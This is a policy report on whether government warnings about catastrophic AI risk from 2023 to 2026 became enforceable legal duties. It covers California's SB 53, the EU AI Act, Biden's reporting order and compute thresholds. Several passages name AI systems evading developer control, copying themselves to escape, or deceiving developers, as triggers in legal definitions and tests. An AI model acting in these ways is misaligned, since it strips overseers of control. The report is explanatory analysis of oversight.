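# From Warnings to Law: Whether Government Statements on Catastrophic AI Risk Became Binding Duties, 2023 to 2026

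## Warnings, pledges and legal duties: how to tell them apart

Since 2023, heads of government have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Very different measures followed: summit declarations, company pledges, US presidential orders, statutes in the European Union and several US states, promised bills, and in 2026 a federal order against a single company. Only some of these measures require developers to do anything, and fewer give a public authority the means to enforce those requirements, though people commonly call them all AI regulation.

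Laws on catastrophic AI risk did not rise and fall with the warnings. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, notes that in 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models and governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. By 2026 the US federal government was opposing state laws on frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), and the international summits had turned to investment and adoption. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier models during this shift away from the concerns of 2023.

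### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or damage in the billions, and each law sets its own threshold. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting lost equity value. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The policy database AGORA reproduces the definition in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

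Other lawmakers defined the risk differently. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the money threshold at $500 million, according to CSIS. The EU uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission includes both risks to fundamental rights and loss of control over a model. One death can be enough for a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, so the same accident may count under EU law but not under California's.

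Five concerns run through the warnings and need separate tracking:

- Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model might give someone without training the guidance that only an expert could give before.
- Large cyberattacks. A model might find and exploit flaws in software on a scale that human attackers cannot match.
- Loss of control. People might no longer be able to direct, correct or stop an AI system.
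- AI that improves itself. AI systems might do the research that produces their own successors, so that capabilities grow faster than anyone can test them.
- AI in nuclear command. A state might let software into the chain that detects an attack, advises leaders or authorises a launch.

Definitions of catastrophic AI risk usually center on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists these first among its examples of catastrophic harm, and they make up most of the definition in California's SB 53. That definition does not include self-improvement. Nuclear command is a different problem because it involves the conduct of governments, and SB 53 expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

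### From a speech to an enforced duty

Between a leader's warning and a fine for a company lie several steps, and an instrument can stop at any of them.

1. Statement: a leader or a government describes a danger. Nobody owes anybody anything as a result.
2. Voluntary commitment: a company or a state makes a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such.
3. Binding duty: a law requires a named class of developers to do something and attaches a legal consequence to breach.
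4. Duty with enforcement powers in force: a public body can already demand information, order changes or impose penalties.
5. Enforced duty: a public body has used those powers against a developer for a breach.

This report devised the scale to compare different kinds of instruments, and no statute or treaty contains it. It measures only legal force, not how much an instrument requires of a company. In the text that AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. This pledge goes further than SB 53, which has more legal force but contains no direct ban of that kind.

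Legal force also doesn't determine whether a measure works. In early 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 US experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The panel found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least. The panel was small and answered before any of the state laws had passed, but the result gives some reason not to read the scale as a ranking of merit.

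A legal duty can be binding long before it is enforceable. The European Commission (2025) explained in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that the duties applied from 2 August 2025, but that its powers to enforce them would begin only on 2 August 2026. For that year, the Commission could take no enforcement action against a developer that broke the law. Since then it has been able to request information, evaluate models, require risk reduction or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

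It is harder to say when enforcement begins. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office uses its powers when it requests information, but a request is not a finding of breach, and a spokesman's threat is a weaker step than a formal request.

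California followed a similar sequence. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November, the office announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A lawsuit goes well beyond an inquiry, but it enforces only the duties on which it rests, and the breach remains an allegation until a court rules or the parties settle.

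### Executive orders and one-off orders

American AI policy has relied heavily on executive orders, which look like laws but mostly do not bind companies. A president uses them to direct the executive branch. A House committee, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, described them in 1957 as orders that generally govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly".

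An executive order can bind private firms indirectly, through a statute. Congress passes a statute that allows the president or an agency to demand something of firms. The president then orders the agency to use that power for a particular purpose, the agency issues a rule or a demand, and the company owes its duty under the statute. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Without such a power, the order binds only the agency. President Biden's order of October 2023, with its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, needed a statute of this kind to reach developers. Even with a statute, a later president can generally revoke the order with a signature.

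An order to study a risk or write guidance therefore creates no duty for developers, but an order that triggers a demand under a statute can create one for as long as the order and the demand remain in force.

A government can also act against one company directly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. Such an order has legal force immediately, and more of it than many statutes have in their first year. But other developers cannot learn from it what to do before releasing their next models. This section therefore treats one-off orders separately from the scale, because they prove that a government has power and is willing to use it but do not set a general rule.

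### Five questions for every instrument

An instrument's place on the scale depends on five questions: whom it binds, what they must do, who can check compliance, what happens after a breach, and whether it is in force in December 2026. The answers can differ within a single law.

SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers have these reporting duties but don't face the penalty. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

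Verification tends to be the weakest element. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Whether a duty is in force may also depend on the product. Under the EU's rules, a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

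### Training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a way to recognise them, preferably before release. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed.

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text in small pieces called tokens, each about a word or less. For many such models a rule of thumb gives the compute:

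training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, derives the factor of six. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six.

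Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. The example resembles Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, for which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25. For the same model, which they call Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

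A second method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. If 16,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed, the model in the example takes about 65 days to train. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%. With that error, the example model's total ranges from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which is still between the two thresholds. For a model estimated at 9 × 10^24, an error of that size could determine whether the strictest duties apply.

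The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models qualify. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS.

Compute is still only a rough guide to danger. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parts for each token, and the formula counts only the active parameters, so a very large model can have a modest total. When a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the European Commission's guidelines also leave out the compute that went into the larger model. A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to that kind of computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes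 that compute may serve best as a simple first filter to identify developers who deserve a closer look. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the threshold.

### Sequence, cause and duties on paper

A law passed after a warning was not necessarily caused by it. Work on the EU's AI Act had begun by 2020, so the warnings of 2023 could at most have shaped its later chapter on general-purpose models. Even that chapter may have been a response to ChatGPT, whose recent release gave leaders and legislators the same reason to act at the same time.

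CSIS prefers the term "coevolution." The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on that code and co-wrote the California report. The same few companies lobbied in both California and the EU. Company practice also influenced the law, since the California legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

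Drafting history is better evidence of what influenced a law than dates are. The findings at the start of SB 53 refer to the California report and to testimony at legislative hearings, but not to any speech by a national leader. This does not rule out an earlier, indirect influence, but anyone who claims there was one needs to provide evidence.

A duty can also be in force but not cover a prominent case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI. Such a gap can arise from how the statute defines a "critical safety incident". The definition requires death or bodily injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. If an intrusion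 injures nobody, causes less than $1 billion in damage and involves no such deception, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it.

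## 2023: what leaders warned of and what they promised

In 2023, industry figures and researchers warned of catastrophic AI risk before heads of government took up the subject. It was discussed at a Senate hearing in Washington in May and at a summit of 28 countries in November. Speakers with much the same fears asked for very different actions, and those who gave grave warnings often promised little. It therefore helps to separate the harm a speaker named, the action the speaker asked for, and any instrument the speaker promised.

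### Licences for powerful models, and a sentence on extinction

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. According to the transcript, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that he might have meant the threat to jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not answered the question. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways.

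When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Before release, models would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what the models of 2023 could do. OpenAI's own products at the time would therefore probably not have needed a licence.

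The other witnesses disagreed about the remedy. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and opposed a new agency. She argued that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not slow down action on present risks. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers. Marcus wanted to go further than Altman in one respect. He proposed a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Hirono was sympathetic but could not picture a licensing scheme for such a broad tool. The testimony did not oblige Congress to act.

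Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities. No leader from Meta signed. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350.

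The sentence calls a harm a priority but proposes no policy to address it, and its organisers seem to have intended this. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble described the aim as making it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks and opening up discussion. The text's brevity probably attracted people who would never have agreed on a policy. It also let politicians use the text for opposite purposes. Within five months, the president of the European Commission had quoted it while urging legislators to pass a law, and the British prime minister had quoted it shortly before explaining why he would not hurry to write one.

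### A world body and a European law

On 18 July, Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres warned of cyberattacks on infrastructure, disinformation, malfunctioning systems, and terrorist, criminal or state use of AI that could kill on a horrific scale. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming" and noted that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks.

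Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and suggested it could draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation body sets technical standards, and the IPCC assesses science and has no authority over anyone. A government could therefore support "a UN body for AI" without accepting inspections. Guterres also gave reasons to doubt that the IAEA's approach would work for AI: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field.

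The Secretary-General was more definite about weapons, calling for states to finish negotiating a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. He also urged them to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. But he had no power to legislate, and on his own authority he could promise only an advisory board that would report on options for global governance by the end of the year.

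Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, already had a bill before the legislature when she gave her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September. She read out the extinction sentence, said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, and asked the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She also called for a body like the IPCC to assess the risks and benefits of AI, and for minimum global standards for its safe and ethical use. She said the Commission would ask companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it applied.

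Of the leaders who spoke in 2023, von der Leyen came closest to linking a warning of extinction to a binding law. But the AI Act predated the warning and, by her own account, began with her promise to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office. She used the warning to argue for speed and did not ask for a new clause on extinction.

### Sunak's argument against rushing to regulate

Six weeks later, a few days before he hosted the world's first AI safety summit, Rishi Sunak (2023) gave the most detailed warning of any head of government that year in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. His government had just published its analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak said at the Royal Society that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it for attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.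 In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

He said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even if the chance was small and uncertain. He also said developers should not be "marking their own homework", because only they were testing their models, even they did not always understand what the models could become capable of, and competition gave them reasons to hurry.

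Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He argued that Britain believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of encouraging it, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. City AM, in *Rishi Sunak*, quoted him repeating both points when he took questions. Instead of a law, he offered an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million already invested in a government taskforce, and an international expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to publish a report on the state of the science.

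In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise that we do not understand AI. He called it overly bleak and pointed to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. Even someone who accepts the premise can reject the conclusion. A law that requires developers to hand over a model for testing, or to report what their own tests found, needs much less knowledge than one that specifies in technical detail what makes a model safe, which nobody knew enough to write in 2023. The new institute had no such testing or reporting law behind it. Sunak said in his speech that companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access", and he announced no power to demand a model or delay its release.

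Still, the worry about premature rules was reasonable. The compute thresholds that other governments chose in those years already miss some of the ways developers make models more capable. Sunak also declined to rush regulation but did not rule it out, and a later British government promised a law on the most powerful models.

### Harris on the word "existential"

US Vice President Kamala Harris (2023) spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined Sunak's summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she accepted that AI might enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that endanger millions, and said that these threats demanded global action. She then asked whether the harms AI was already causing were not also existential for the people affected. Her examples were an old man who loses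 his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked the same about democracy when people can no longer tell fact from fiction.

Harris concluded that AI safety must cover the full spectrum of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Her best evidence was that AI was already harming identifiable people, while the mass-casualty attack was a forecast. A safety policy that addressed only the forecast attack would not help people already harmed, such as the man without health insurance.

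But Harris's argument changes the meaning of "existential". An existential threat is normally a threat to humanity's existence, a disaster after which nobody is left to correct the mistake. By contrast, a court can free and compensate a wrongly imprisoned man, and a legislature can then change the rules on facial recognition. Harris herself noted that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies, but such laws suit a faulty insurance algorithm better than a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Lawmakers later divided on the same question, with the EU including risks to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and California leaving them out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

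Harris took nearly the opposite view to Sunak on legislation. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing, public safety and democracy. She called on Congress to legislate swiftly but named no bill. The binding requirement in her speech was that AI developers give the government the results of their safety tests. It came from an executive order that, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), President Biden had signed on 30 October. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute to write testing standards, and said that 30 countries had joined an American set of principles on the military use of AI.

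### What 28 countries agreed at Bletchley

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its main product was a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China, the United States, India and Brazil, agreed to it together with the EU, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, but the declaration does not use the word "extinction". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned problems controlling systems that do not follow human intent.

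The governments committed themselves to very little in the Declaration. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but only in a "context-appropriate" way. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ according to each country's circumstances and laws. They also resolved to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. As of December 2026, the Declaration still binds no developer, gives nobody the power to check anything, and attaches no consequence to inaction.

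Its value was diplomatic, because American and Chinese representatives put their countries' names to the same description of the danger. If Sunak was right, it was also the first international statement on these risks. The agreement did not extend to testing models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate statement from the second day, names ten countries, but not China, along with the EU and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

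Two of the subject's five recurring concerns are almost absent from the 2023 texts. Neither the Declaration nor the speeches by Guterres, von der Leyen, Sunak and Harris discuss AI that improves itself, and only Guterres asked for a rule on human control of nuclear weapons.

### The White House commitments and what companies disclosed

The companies themselves had made promises in July, when the White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple in July 2024. Both von der Leyen and Harris cited the commitments, Harris as an "initial step". Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight promises:

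1. Test models by attacking them, with in-house and outside testers (red-teaming), for risks including weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models, since a thief who copies them can run the model.
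4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how safe they are.
7. Do research on risks to society, including bias and privacy.
8. Use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. For the September signatories, the comparison was with each company's own most advanced model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and a company that broke a promise faced no penalty. The later repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments, but they had no legal force in 2023 and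 have none in December 2026.

To find out what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

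The audit measures disclosure, so a score of zero does not prove a broken promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it, and score zero. The audit also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

The average company scored about 53%:

| Share of 30 indicators met | Companies |
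|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

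The results for each promise are more informative about catastrophic risk. The promise on watermarks scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34%. Protection of model weights scored lowest, with eleven companies receiving zero. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual company scores they report average 17%, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft meeting two of the three indicators and Google and Amazon meeting one each.

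Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House list. They were also the only two to document sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Some of this non-disclosure is defensible, since a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. Several signatories also build few models of their own, so the promise to protect model weights barely applied to them. But the promises that bear most directly on weapons, theft and loss of control were the hardest for outsiders to verify, and the White House had set up no body that could check beyond the public record.

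### The statements side by side

| Statement (2023) | Harm named | Action requested | Instrument promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, US Senate, 16 May | Significant harm to the world, in unspecified ways | Licensing agency, safety tests, independent audits | None |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Human extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority | None |
| Guterres, 18 July | Mass death through misuse, cyberattacks, AI combined with nuclear weapons | UN body, ban on some autonomous weapons by 2026, human control of nuclear weapons | Advisory board |
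| White House commitments, from July | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous systems, harms to society | Testing, security and reporting by companies | Voluntary commitments |
| Von der Leyen, 13 September | Extinction, in the words of the May statement | Adoption of the AI Act, global scientific panel | AI Act, already before the legislature |
| Sunak, 26 October | Weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, loss of control | Testing by governments, shared understanding of risks | AI Safety Institute; no law for now |
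| Harris, 1 November | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, present harms to individuals and democracy | Legislation by Congress | Reporting of test results under an executive order, US AI Safety Institute |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November | Catastrophic harm through misuse or problems of control | Openness from developers, national policies | Research network, further summits |

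## October 2023 to January 2025: the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order

The safety-test reporting that Harris announced in London was the only measure American leaders put forward in 2023 that was mandatory for companies. It came from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed two days earlier. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, such as reports, guidelines and pilot projects. Section 4.2 could bind private firms because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from it.

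### From the statute to a survey

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War and has renewed it 53 times, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. Presidents have mostly used it to secure supplies. President Trump used it during the pandemic to control exports of medical goods and raise production, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). Biden relied on a less familiar part, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where this helps to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

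An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. Biden gave the department 90 days to use the power on AI developers. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question, as it later recounted in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Three days later, the White House announced that agencies had used the Act to "compel" developers to report.

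From then on the duty was binding. Wilfully refusing a demand for information under the Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to build a frontier model, so the deterrent was the prospect of prosecution.

### Who had to report

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human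 control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

The order also set numerical triggers, which applied until Commerce wrote its own. BIS proposed changes to some of them in September 2024.

| Trigger | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, general | More than 10^26 operations in training | Unchanged |
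| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

Biological sequence data means the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins. The threshold for models trained on such data was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be useful to a weapon-maker at a much smaller size. A biological model may exceed this threshold without meeting the definition, although Morrison Foerster assumed that any model above either threshold would meet it. By the usual formula, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 3.4 trillion tokens takes more than 10^23 operations, but the model has too few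 parameters to meet the definition.

Morrison Foerster put the cluster threshold at around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure uses a peak speed that counts sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS excluded sparsity in its proposal, which raises the number to about 100,000. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Before any training began, the government could therefore learn from cluster reports who was able to train a covered model.

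An official at the briefing on the order said that existing models would fall below the reporting thresholds and that the next generation would probably exceed them. The general threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Nearly a year after the order, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

### What they had to disclose

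A developer of a covered model had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital protection of the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of large clusters had to report where these were and how much computing power each contained.

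The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to hand over the results of any tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The order thus covered weapons, cyberattacks and part of the worry about loss of control, but it did not mention AI that improves itself.

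The order mostly required developers to report on the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House in July, although Roll Call described it as codifying the commitments themselves. Under the interim rules, a developer had to report the results of tests it "has conducted", so one that had run no tests had no results to send. A company had to describe how it guarded its model weights but did not have to meet any security standard. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to license a model, delay its release or withdraw it, so a developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without breaching the order.

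The public would not have learned of it either. The Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. The government gained information that companies had previously shared only voluntarily, but officials would have had to rely on persuasion or another law to act on it.

### The attempt at a permanent reporting rule

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation requiring regular reports. Every quarter, a company would notify BIS of any covered training run or cluster planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify a reply. After its last covered activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters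 that it had nothing to report. The rule would have applied to universities and individuals as well as companies. BIS expected compliance to take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each.

BIS would still have depended on what developers chose to write in their reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked BIS in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to add a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report directly. The comment period closed on 11 October, and the Biden administration left office 101 days later without publishing a final rule (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*).

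### Checks on cloud customers

A foreign group can train a large model without owning chips by renting them from an American cloud company. Biden addressed this under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The emergency, over foreign cyberattacks, dated from 2015. The proposal also rested on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

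BIS published the draft on 29 January 2024. It would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could assist in cyberattacks. Failing to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. BIS never made the draft final, though it had almost a full year to do so, longer than it had for the reporting rule.

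The gap it addressed was still open in the summer of 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that export controls generally do not stop a data centre from renting out computing power to customers in countries where it could not ship the chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS control such remote access. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. The bill goes further than Biden's draft because it would let BIS require a licence, while the draft would mainly have required names and reports. A separate House text from the same month, the U.S. Congress' *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would write the identity checks into statute.

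### Screening synthetic DNA

The order also dealt with the materials for biological weapons. A model's advice is less useful to someone who cannot get the necessary DNA. Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order, and suppliers can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for such screening. NIST was to work with industry on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security was to test whether the checks could be evaded. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier that refused to screen would lose federally funded business but break no law, and privately funded buyers could still use it.

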